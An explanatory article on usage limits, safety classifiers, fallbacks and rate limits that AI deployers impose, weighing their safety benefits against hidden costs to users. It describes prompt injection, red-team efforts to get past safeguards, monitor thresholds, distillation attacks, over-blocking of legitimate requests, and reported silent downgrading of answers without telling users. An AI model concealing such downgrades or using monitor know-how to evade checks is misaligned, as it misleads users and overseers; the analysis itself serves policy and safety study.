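# Capability Restrictions Imposed by AI Deployers for Safety, and Their Hidden Costs

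## What deployers restrict and why

A capability restriction is a limit that a company places on a finished artificial intelligence (AI) model when it offers the model to users. The model stays the same, but users may get shorter conversations, fewer answers per hour, no access to the web, or a weaker model for certain questions. Some restrictions are meant for safety, either to make it harder to use the model to attack a computer network or design a weapon, or to contain the model's own mistakes. Others ration scarce computing power or protect revenue. All of them make the service less useful to users in some way, and the figures companies use to judge the restrictions leave out part of that loss.

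A model's developer is the company that trains it. The deployer makes the model available and sets the terms of use. One company often does both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude. A firm that builds a product on another company's model is also a deployer, and so is an employer that decides which functions its staff may switch on.

### The path of a request

A chat application sends each question a user types to the deployer's servers. Programs can also send requests, through an application programming interface (API), and can send thousands in the time a person needs to write one. The server first checks who is making the request, which country it comes from, which plan the account is on, and how much the account has already used. The deployer can reject or delay the request at this stage.

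Next the server assembles the text that the model will read. Language models keep no memory between requests, so the server sends the earlier conversation with each new question, along with attached files and the deployer's standing instructions. Software splits this text into tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. The context window is the maximum number of tokens that the model can take into account at once. A deployer can set a lower limit than the model allows, and the oldest parts of a long conversation then drop out, or a summary replaces them (compaction). Long conversations also use up an allowance faster, because every turn includes the whole conversation. According to Anthropic's *About Claude's Pro Plan Usage*, the number of messages a subscriber can send depends on the length of the conversation and of any attached files.

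Many deployers also run a classifier, a smaller model that flags requests, answers, or both when they belong to a restricted category. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes several designs. A deployer can ask a second language model whether a text is harmful, which is easy to set up but slow and expensive at volume. It can train a dedicated classifier, which takes longer to build but can check an answer while the main model is still writing it. A probe, a simple detector that uses the main model's internal calculations instead of its words, is the cheapest to run. The deployer has to choose a threshold for each design. A more sensitive setting catches more dangerous requests but also produces more false positives, meaning legitimate requests that the safeguard blocks or downgrades.

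After a flag, the deployer can block the answer, alter it, end the session or send the case to a human reviewer. It can also use a fallback, which hands the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic uses fallbacks with Claude Fable 5. With Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, it uses them for a narrow set of higher-risk requests and blocks some others outright.

The last place a deployer can set a limit is between the model and the outside world. A language model only produces text, so to search the web, run code or send an email it needs a tool, which is an outside function run by the surrounding software. The model writes a call, and the software executes it and adds the result to the model's context. If the software blocks the call, the action does not happen, so a restriction on tools holds even when an attacker has tricked the model.

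### Kinds of limit

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has the fullest list of these measures. It is a plan for emergencies in which a developer discovers after release that a model is more dangerous than its tests suggested and needs something less drastic than switching it off.

| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
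| User-based restrictions | Blocking particular people or groups; admitting only approved ones |
| Access frequency limits | Caps on prompts, on calls to other software, on the number of users, and on the number of applications built on the model |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Smaller context windows; resetting the session after a set number of prompts; no further training by users; filters on outputs; removal of dangerous abilities; limits on autonomy and on how many users one running copy of the model can interact with |
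| Use-case restrictions | Bans on high-stakes applications; narrower, single-purpose versions; limits on tools |
| Shutdown | Withdrawal from the market; cutting the power; destroying the model; a moratorium until an independent review |

A few entries, such as retraining a model to remove a dangerous ability, change the model itself, so they are not capability restrictions in the sense used here. The whole list is also meant for models that stay on the company's servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, anyone can run it without the limits, and O'Brien and colleagues consider the measures largely unenforceable in that case.

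Deployers now use many of these measures as standing features of ordinary products. Four kinds matter most.

A context cap limits how much text, or how many turns of conversation, a model can take into account at once. Microsoft imposed one in February 2023, when it limited Bing Chat conversations to five turns. OpenAI applies a milder restriction to its long-context models, allowing use of the full context window but counting very long requests against a separate limit.

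A token quota limits the tokens that a task or an account may consume. The weekly allowance on Claude subscriptions is in effect a token quota, although Anthropic has described it to customers in hours of use. A rate limit restricts the number of requests per unit of time. OpenAI applies both to its API and calls both "rate limits". Which one a user reaches first depends on how long their requests are. In OpenAI's example, an account limited to 20 requests per minute reaches that limit with 20 short requests, even if they contain almost none of the 150,000 tokens also allowed in that minute. Someone who pastes in a few very long documents would reach the token limit first.

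Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts the model's tools to guard against prompt injection, an attack in which a third party hides instructions in a web page or document to get the model to leak private data. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the setting limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network, and turns off functions such as Agent Mode, in which the model carries out tasks by itself. OpenAI offers it to people willing to give up some functions for stricter protection and says that most users do not need it. In a company account, an administrator can impose it on a group of staff and choose which connected applications still work, so in that case the employer is the deployer.

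A rate limit leaves the quality of each answer unchanged, but it restricts how many steps a model can take in a row, which is a large part of what a model can do on long tasks. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical case. A company raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour, without changing the model. Home-made agents (programs that call a model repeatedly to pursue a goal) had been stalling several minutes into each hour, but now they run without a break and become useful for the first time. Start-ups build products on them, and other people use them to destabilise a small country's government. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except a list of safety-critical customers.

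### Three motives for one limit

A cap on requests can slow down an attacker, keep overloaded servers running, or give customers a reason to buy a more expensive plan. OpenAI says the rate limits on its API protect against abuse, keep access fair for all customers, and control the total load. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the service to overload it, so even the reason that sounds like safety is mostly about capacity. The limits also rise automatically as a customer's total purchases grow, which suggests a commercial motive.

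The distinction matters for any weighing of costs and benefits. If a limit exists because there are too few chips, its cost to users is not a price paid for safety, and complaints about it are poor evidence on whether safety measures are too strict. The reverse error is to credit a commercial limit with a safety benefit that nobody designed it to have. Companies' own explanations help only so far, since they have reason to choose the more flattering motive. Three questions about how a limit behaves are more informative:

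- Would the limit remain if computing were free?
- Does it tighten as the task becomes more dangerous?
- Who can get it lifted: people whose identity and purpose the deployer has checked, or people who pay?

The weekly limits on Claude are a fairly clear case. Anthropic announced them in July 2025, on top of an existing limit that reset every five hours, and they fell mainly on heavy users of the programming tool Claude Code. The company expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, according to the announcement quoted in Willison (2025), and mentioned one customer on a $200 plan who had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage". VentureBeat reported that the limits were also a response to people running Claude around the clock, sharing accounts or reselling access. Most subscribers to the largest plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week of Sonnet 4, a mid-sized model, but only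 24 to 40 hours of the larger Opus 4. Anyone who ran out could buy more at the standard API price.

None of this depends on what the user is doing. Harmless requests use up the allowance as fast as dangerous ones of the same length, and users can pay to continue. The question about free computing is usually hypothetical, but in May 2026 it could be partly answered. According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the company gained the use of a data centre with more than 220,000 processors. On the same day it doubled the five-hour limits in Claude Code, ended a reduction that had applied to some plans at peak hours, and raised the API limits for its Opus models. Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026) adds that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the purpose of the deal was to raise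 limits for subscribers. These limits had been tighter at peak demand and loosened the day new processors became available, so they are capacity limits.

Commercial motives are involved too. If computing cost nothing, heavy users on flat subscriptions would not lose the company money either, so the first question separates safety from the other two motives better than it separates those two from each other. The later history of the weekly limit looks more like pricing. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) presents a 50% increase from mid-May as a limited-time offer that excluded free plans. In August Anthropic announced a permanent increase of 25% over the standard level, to start in September when the offer ended. Reece (2026), a software developer who quoted the announcement on his blog, needed several readings to see that this was bad news. Going from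 150% of the standard allowance to 125% is a cut of 17%. Whether users had gained or lost depended on the baseline, and the same problem arises in any attempt to measure how much users lose from a limit. A purely commercial limit is easier to identify. Under Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, the more expensive plans include the Fable models, while subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan pay for them by use.

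OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes safeguards for API models that the company rates "High" or "Critical" for cyber risk. The safeguards monitor for suspicious cyber activity, and OpenAI temporarily withdraws access to the model when that activity passes a certain threshold. More processors would not remove the reason for this restriction, and customers cannot lift it by buying more credits. Security professionals can, however, apply for reviewed access through one of several trusted access programmes, which ease restrictions for users whose identity and purpose the deployer has checked. OpenAI acknowledges that the system may flag legitimate security research. If a customer's software does not label its individual users, suspicious traffic from one of them can also lead OpenAI to withdraw access from the whole organisation.

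A safety limit can look just like a capacity limit from outside. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the company held back full API access because it judged that the model had crossed a new threshold of cyber risk. Full access would have let customers automate the model at scale. Customers who wanted to run thousands of requests an hour were blocked, just as they would have been by a shortage of chips.

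The word "verified" can also mean different things. Since late October 2026, verified subscribers to Claude's $200 Ultra plan have had no five-hour limit, while subscribers to the $100 plan still have one. According to 林 (2026), in *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制*, a Taiwanese news report, the verification is automatic, draws on factors such as the account's history and payment record, and is meant to prevent fraud and abuse. It does not check what the subscriber wants the model for, so the third question has to include what the deployer verified.

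Limits against copying a model are harder to classify. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies commonly use this technique to make cheaper versions of their own models, but rivals can use it too. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic responded by building classifiers to detect such traffic and tightening the verification of accounts for education, security research and start-ups. It also began work on changes that would make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. Its safety argument is that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's protections against, for example, work on biological weapons. Anthropic is equally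 open that distillation lets competitors acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them.

These limits would remain even if computing were free, so capacity is not the motive. High volume, repetition and a focus on the material most valuable for training trigger detection, and Anthropic's sample prompt is a harmless instruction to act as an expert data analyst. The restriction therefore tightens with the commercial value of the material and hardly at all with the danger of any single request. This fits a commercial motive, but it also fits the safety argument, which concerns the finished copy rather than the individual answers. If Anthropic refused to license distillation to a competitor with strong safeguards of its own, that would be better evidence, because safety could not then be the whole explanation.

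### Hidden costs

Some costs of a restriction are obvious, as when a subscriber reaches a weekly limit, sees a message, and either waits or pays. A hidden cost is a loss that does not appear in the figures used to judge a restriction, which are usually the share of requests that a safeguard refuses, the share of users that a limit affects, and the model's scores on standard tests.

An incident with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 illustrates how a loss of capability can be hard to detect. In the Hacker News thread *Ask HN* (2026), a subscriber wrote that the model had worked normally in the morning but had become slower and noticeably different in the afternoon. After turning on detailed logs, the subscriber found that the older GPT-5.2 was answering. This is one person's account, and the subscriber could only guess at the cause, but the guess is plausible. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing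 GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user relayed what reads as a notice from the company. According to this notice, the company's cybersecurity checks were rerouting some people, who could regain the model by verifying themselves, and the company planned to add notifications.

A count of refusals would have missed this, because every request received an answer. Tests of GPT-5.3-Codex would have missed it too, because the model had not changed. OpenAI's records presumably showed the switch, but not the weaker code or the hours people spent looking for a fault in their own work. Someone who never opened the logs may have concluded that the new model was not very good.

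OpenAI has since started showing users of some newer models a message when a request needs extra safety checks. The message offers a faster model that may handle complex requests less well, so users at least know about the switch and can decide whether to wait. No one has measured how much worse the faster model's answer is for that task, or how much work goes undone because people see the message a few times and stop asking.

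## How a limit's benefit and cost can be weighed

Nearly every measure that keeps people from misusing an AI model also hinders people with good reasons to use it. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), which they wrote to help developers and governments decide when restricting a capability is worth the loss.

### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

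Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (% true positives ÷ % false positives) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

The Value Ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio measures how well a restriction tells the two apart and how much it changes the cases it catches. If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it destroys value. (The paper also defines targetedness in words, and that definition is the formula upside down. The formula fits the argument better, since a higher number then means a better-aimed restriction.)

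In early 2023, OpenAI's detector for AI-written text caught 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text, so its detection rate was just under 3 times its false-positive rate. Anderljung and Hazell doubted that this was good enough to help against email fraud. A filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones has a ratio of 95, but even that is too low if harmful requests are rare enough.

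Restricting a model is usually a blunt way to prevent harm because it happens so early. When someone asks how to break into a particular network, the company running the model often cannot tell whether that person is responsible for the network's security. Police, courts and social media platforms act later, when they can see what the person did. Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer those later measures, and they see the strongest case for restricting capabilities under three conditions:

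- Later measures do not work well enough. Defending against nuclear weapons is very difficult, for example, so states try to stop their spread.
- The harm is large. If misuse outweighs legitimate use, as with software made to undress people in photographs, society can do without the capability altogether. If legitimate use is worth more, severe harm still justifies spending a lot on a well-aimed restriction.
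- The restriction has little effect on legitimate users.

Anderljung and Hazell's summary for a wider audience, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, requires only that "some or all" of these conditions hold, so they are factors to consider and not a strict test. Drug-discovery software is a good candidate for a limit. It can propose poisons as well as medicines, and by the time of a chemical attack it is too late to respond. A developer that keeps the software on its own servers can withhold compounds above a set toxicity and let approved researchers apply for them. Targeted phishing emails, which trick a particular person into revealing passwords or other secrets, are a worse candidate because they can look much like ordinary marketing, so a filter would block a lot of legitimate work.

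The ratios cover only deliberate misuse. The same arithmetic works for a limit meant to contain a model's own mistakes, with the model's harmful actions counted instead of misuses.

### The safety-usefulness frontier

A deployer also has to decide how much usefulness to give up in total. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026), by Buck Shlegeris, treats this as choosing a point on a curve that relates safety to usefulness. Redwood works on keeping AI systems safe even if they cannot be trusted.

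Each possible way of deploying a model can be plotted as a point on a graph of usefulness against safety. The frontier connects the points at which the deployer cannot gain safety without losing usefulness. A better technique pushes the frontier outward, so the deployer gains more safety for the same loss of usefulness. A larger safety budget, meaning a greater willingness to give up usefulness, moves the deployer along the frontier. For example, making a classifier's threshold more sensitive moves the deployer along the frontier, while training a more accurate classifier pushes the frontier outward. Some restrictions are inefficient and leave the deployer short of the frontier, such as cutting every conversation short when a filter would have given the same protection with less loss of usefulness.

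An expensive measure can be affordable if it is applied to only a few actions. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of spending 100 times the usual amount on the most dangerous 0.1% of a model's actions, which raises the total cost by only about 10%. Finding that 0.1% is difficult, though. If the detector also picks out 1% of the harmless actions, and they get the same extra spending, the total cost slightly more than doubles.

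Shlegeris first used the frontier to think about a reasonable developer in a hurry, perhaps because a competitor is only a year behind. This developer wants safety and picks the measures that reduce risk most for their cost. The frontier is also useful when a developer cares less about the risk but has to bargain with people who care more, such as valued employees who might quit. If those employees can choose concessions up to a certain total cost, they will also pick the most efficient ones.

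The model fails when a developer acts to satisfy third parties with different beliefs about the risk. A company that wants to appease its critics will adopt whichever measures do so with the least burden to itself. Outside risk assessors have to concentrate on what they can justify to their audience, and a law may prescribe particular measures in advance. In these cases, there is no general safety budget to enlarge. Shlegeris suggests rating each measure by its political feasibility, which depends on both how much it burdens the developer and how easily outsiders can understand and verify it. For instance, a developer can show a legislator a message refusing all questions about viruses more easily than a detector that works unseen, even if the detector does more for safety.

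When the developer and the people pushing for safety disagree, Shlegeris's usefulness axis measures whatever the developer's decisions aim at. If a restriction harms users a great deal but does not affect the developer's revenue, reputation or other goals, the graph does not show the loss.

### Counting requests

To compare one filter with another, a deployer needs an estimate of what each achieves and what it costs. The simplest account counts requests:

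Benefit = harmful requests × share stopped × harm of each × (1 − substitution)

Cost = legitimate requests × false positive rate × loss from each

Substitution is the share of stopped users who succeed anyway with another model or method. It is one reason why stopping a request may have little effect on the harm. The two lines contain the same quantities as Anderljung and Hazell's ratios.

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A filter stops 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. On average, it stops 9.5 harmful requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones, or roughly 1,050 legitimate requests for each harmful one. If 80% of the people whose harmful requests are stopped then succeed elsewhere, the filter prevents only 1.9 harms. It is worthwhile only if preventing one harm outweighs about 5,260 wrongful blocks.

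| Change to the example | Wrongful blocks per harm prevented |
|---|---|
| No substitution | about 1,050 |
| 80% substitution | about 5,260 |
| 80% substitution, and the filter stops 99% of harmful requests | about 5,050 |
| 80% substitution, and a false positive rate of 0.1% | about 530 |
| 80% substitution, and 100 harmful requests per million | about 530 |
| 99% substitution | about 105,000 |

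Catching nearly all harmful requests instead of 95% hardly changes the result. Lowering the false positive rate matters far more. How rare harmful requests are and how easily people can go elsewhere also matter far more, but the deployer controls neither.

Whether 5,260 wrongful blocks for each harm prevented is too many depends on how much each block burdens the user and how serious the harm is. If each blocked user loses a minute rewording the question, the total is about 88 hours of people's time. That is a small loss for preventing a serious crime, but far too much for preventing a rude joke. If each user loses an hour, the total is almost three years of full-time work.

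Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to these numbers, because test sets contain far more misuse than real traffic does. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes this point about precision, the share of flags that are correct. Precision depends on how common misuse is, which a benchmark's designers choose. In the worked example precision is about 0.1%, although the same filter would look excellent on a test set that was half harmful. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on defences against impersonation and similar fraud, describes a case with much better precision, 47.4%, where one interaction in 1,000 is an attack and the defence lets 99.9% of the honest ones through. The paper leaves open whether that is acceptable, because that depends on the cost of an intervention and the harm it prevents. It also recommends saving the checks for high-value decisions,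 where attacks are more common.

The deployer cannot always choose a low false positive rate, because many monitors give each case one of only a few scores. If 0.5% of harmless cases receive the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least those 0.5%, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out.

The formula also uses averages, while requests within a single category can differ widely. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating each cybersecurity request separately. Experts judge how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much damage that attack could do, and how much expertise the answer demonstrates. They also judge how far the answer would improve someone's defences and how often legitimate users ask for such things. A request to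 check private code for common weaknesses contributes little to an attack and a lot to defence, but a filter that blocks the whole topic blocks it along with requests to write an attack. The ratings are expert judgements and do not add up to a single number. Linder and colleagues also warn that rating requests one by one misses attacks built from many requests that each look minor.

### From requests to risk

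Real attacks can take weeks or months, and an attacker who meets a safeguard may keep trying. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, therefore measure safeguards by how much time they add to an attack. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. This one concerns a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help a novice (a person with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm.

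The developer first measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a paid team of testers tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. For each tester, the developer plots the time spent against the number of requests fulfilled. It then adds time for safeguards tested separately, such as account bans, and combines the curves into one estimate.

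The next step uses two estimates that do not depend on the safeguards. The first is a curve showing a novice's chance of success after a given amount of time. Experts draw one curve for a world without the assistant and another for a world in which the assistant answers everything. The second estimate is how long different people would persist before giving up.

The developer then shifts the curve for the unprotected assistant. If a novice needed one month with that assistant to reach a certain chance of success, and getting past the safeguards takes two more months, then reaching the same chance now takes three months. For each version of the world, the risk is

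R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* the expected damage from a success, *p(t)* the chance of success after time *t*, and *f(t)* the distribution of the time people will invest. The integral averages the chance of success over all attempts. Subtracting the risk without the assistant from the risk with the protected assistant gives the uplift, the amount of risk that the deployment adds. (The paper's equation for the world without the assistant contains the wrong curve, but the text makes the intention clear.)

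The following example uses invented numbers. Each month of work with the assistant takes two additional months of getting past safeguards.

| Time a person will invest | Share of attempts | Success without the assistant | With an unprotected assistant | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 10% | 0.4% | 3% | 0.5% |
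| Average over all attempts | | 0.07% | 0.72% | 0.11% |

With ten attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success, the expected number of deaths is 70 a year without the assistant, 720 with the unprotected assistant and 110 with the protected one. A patient person can get past the safeguards, but they still reduce the uplift from 650 deaths a year to 40 because most people run out of time.

The baseline includes help available from other sources. If a rival model without safeguards already offers the same help, an attempt to cause harm is more likely to succeed without this assistant, so this assistant's safeguards prevent less harm.

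Clymer and colleagues expect protection to change after release, because many more people will then be looking for gaps. The developer they describe keeps testing and promises to correct the deployment within a month if the estimated risk approaches the limit. In a simulation in which the safeguards suddenly fail, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, so a correction within a month would come in time. A month would be too slow for a harm that someone could cause in a few days.

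The method also helps to interpret test results. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 40 times as long to get past the later model's safeguards against biological misuse as the earlier one's. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. That is a large improvement, but several hours would hardly deter someone prepared to spend months, if that were all the time it took. Novices may need much longer than experts, and bans or quick repairs would add to the time. The Institute warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the answers could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

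Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model and say that some of the six assumptions they list are false. One of the six is that the number of attempts per year is fixed. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, assumes instead that AI help would roughly double the share of science graduates who try. If he is right, a poorly protected assistant is more dangerous than the uplift model suggests, and good safeguards prevent more harm. Another assumption is that an assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. In the cyberattack models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), AI also increased the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack.

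The remaining assumptions are that attempts are independent, that none succeeds in under two weeks, that safeguards do not change which requests people make, and that requests beyond a fixed daily number do not really help a novice. In the example safety case, experts put that daily number at three. If that were accurate, a cap of 50 requests a day would not slow the harmful project, although it might slow the search for gaps in the safeguards. Honest users with a lot of work would still reach the cap.

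The safety case covers only the benefit of a restriction. A developer could meet its risk limit by refusing every question about biology, and the calculation would not include the loss to students and doctors.

### How good the guesses are

Tests of the safeguards measure how long it takes to get past them. The developer relies on expert judgement for most of the other quantities, including the number of attempts and the damage a successful one would cause.

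In cybersecurity, experts can compare their estimates with decades of recorded incidents. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the base rate of attempted, sophisticated modern biological attacks as "effectively zero", so experts on biological risk have to reason about attacks that have not happened. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) said that few people know enough about both the relevant danger and AI development. Even in cybersecurity, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers yet.

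Righetti shows how wide the uncertainty is. He considers epidemics caused by individuals or very small groups in a future where AI gives strong help with both laboratory work and planning. In his central estimate, the annual probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. The 90% range for the higher probability is 0.15% to 13%, and the range for expected deaths is 1,200 to 305,000. A restriction whose benefit is ten times its cost at the central estimate could therefore have a cost greater than its benefit at the low end. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the report and gave similar medians. Because they were responding to his analysis, their agreement supports it less than separate estimates would have.

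The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) comes closest to a direct estimate of what safeguards achieve. Among the 46 experts surveyed, the median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% if models also had safeguards and screening of DNA orders was compulsory. Because the 0.4% estimate covers both measures together, it does not isolate the effect of restricting models.

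Most participants in the same survey expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems on paper until after 2030. But a test in April 2025 found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do it.

The experts were wrong in the other direction about physical laboratory work. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a randomised trial (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting biology tasks, some with only the internet and others with AI models as well.

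| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasts | 12% | 27% |
| Novices who completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant, and the estimates of the virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the report on the trial, found that participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone's hands may teach laboratory technique better than text does. On computer-based biology tasks, by contrast, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). The laboratory trial used models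 from the summer of 2025, so it cannot rule out a larger effect from current ones.

After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3% to 0.2%. That may be reasonable, since laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles, but the final figure then depends mostly on judgements the trial did not test. A quarter of the original estimates were at or below 0.005% and another quarter were at or above 1%, a 200-fold spread.

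Experts give even more alarming answers to broader questions. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave at least a 10% probability of catastrophe within five years for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey counted losses of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, so its figures are not directly comparable with those for epidemics. Still, a deployer's view of expert opinion can depend heavily on which survey it consults.

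Clymer and colleagues handle uncertainty by choosing cautious values, but they warn that overly cautious evaluations can "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly. Excess caution also burdens legitimate users, because a higher estimate of harm makes more wrongful blocks look justified.

### Costs that the formula leaves out

On the cost side, the formula counts only wrongful blocks, so it would miss several other kinds of loss even if the estimates of harm were perfect.

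Deployers sometimes downgrade a service without telling users. One subscriber found in the logs that GPT-5.3-Codex had been switched to an older model without notice. A deployer can also weaken answers without switching models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without notifying the user.

Anderljung and Hazell note that restrictions often work best when few people know the details, just as speed cameras work best when drivers do not know where they are. An attacker who does not notice a downgrade also has less reason to switch to another model. But secrecy also prevents honest users from noticing the downgrade.

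Schmalbach (2026), in *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, proposes attaching a "route receipt" to each answer, a short record of which model produced it and whether it involved a fallback or safety measure. He checked the documentation of eight AI platforms and software systems for running models. Several record some of this information, but none provides a complete record for each answer. Without complete records, outsiders cannot reliably count downgrades.

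Another hidden cost is lost defensive work, a risk OpenAI concedes in *Trusted Access for Cyber*. The formula would count a blocked security review as one lost request. But if the review would have found a flaw in widely used software, most of the loss falls on people who never sent a request. Linder and colleagues observe that defensive value builds up across many users, while the danger often comes from a few highly capable attackers. Those attackers are probably the best at finding substitutes, so a broad ban may hinder them less than it hinders defenders.

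Users can also lose trust in the service. The secret limits on Fable 5 caused such an outcry that Anthropic promised to make them visible and admitted, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, 2026). If users leave because they have lost trust, a deployer that tracks only blocks could mistake their departure for an improvement. In the worked example, if a fifth of legitimate users stopped using the model, wrongful blocks would fall from 10,000 to 8,000.

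Finally, a restriction can reduce safety as a side effect. Anderljung and Hazell warn that cutting off academics for fear of misuse would weaken society's ability to examine powerful models and find their faults. The first deployer also can no longer monitor users who switch to a less protected model. These losses reduce the restriction's safety benefit, which is small in the worked example. The filter prevents 1.9 harms per million requests, so two equally serious harms from unrepaired software or weaker scrutiny over the same million requests would cancel out the benefit.

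## Experiments on token quotas and rate limits

A token quota protects people only if it stops dangerous work that would otherwise have succeeded, and it spares useful work only if that work needs fewer tokens than dangerous work. The best evidence on both points comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which in 2026 gave models different numbers of tokens for the same tasks. AISI was studying evaluation budgets (the tokens a tester allows for each attempt), not safety quotas, and nobody in the experiments was trying to get around a limit. The results therefore indicate what a user who accepted a quota would be unable to do.

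### Success rates and token budgets

AISI and the security company Irregular began with private cybersecurity tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, far more than a context window holds, so compaction replaced earlier parts of each session with a summary. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. An attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so the price of tokens would hardly deter a serious attacker.

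*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) extended the work to seven benchmarks. The two cybersecurity benchmarks used existing AISI data. Ten models had attempted 71 short tasks with up to 50 million tokens, and five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted the other five benchmarks, which cover programming, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge. The researchers recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded, so they could tell from one long attempt whether a smaller budget would have been enough. On the 71 cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

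The scoring was generous because a model could submit up to 999 answers, and on most benchmarks a single correct one counted as success. In all the cyber attempts and half of the others, the model also got automatic feedback on whether each answer was right. Attackers often get such feedback, because a break-in either works or fails, but someone with a hard academic question usually does not.

AISI also expresses its results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a given probability, mostly 80% in AISI's work. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task, which means it should succeed four times out of five on similar cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

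AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the cyber horizon of the best recent models rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. Still, the horizon clearly rises with more tokens. One model's rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, well within the range of the tasks.

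### What a quota would cut

Larger token budgets also help with useful work, though unevenly. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on programming tasks by about 25%. A budget of up to 5 million tokens improved performance by about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Larger budgets brought no real gain on HealthBench, which grades answers in medical conversations.

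McFadyen and colleagues started from the budgets that testers normally use, some of which are already large:

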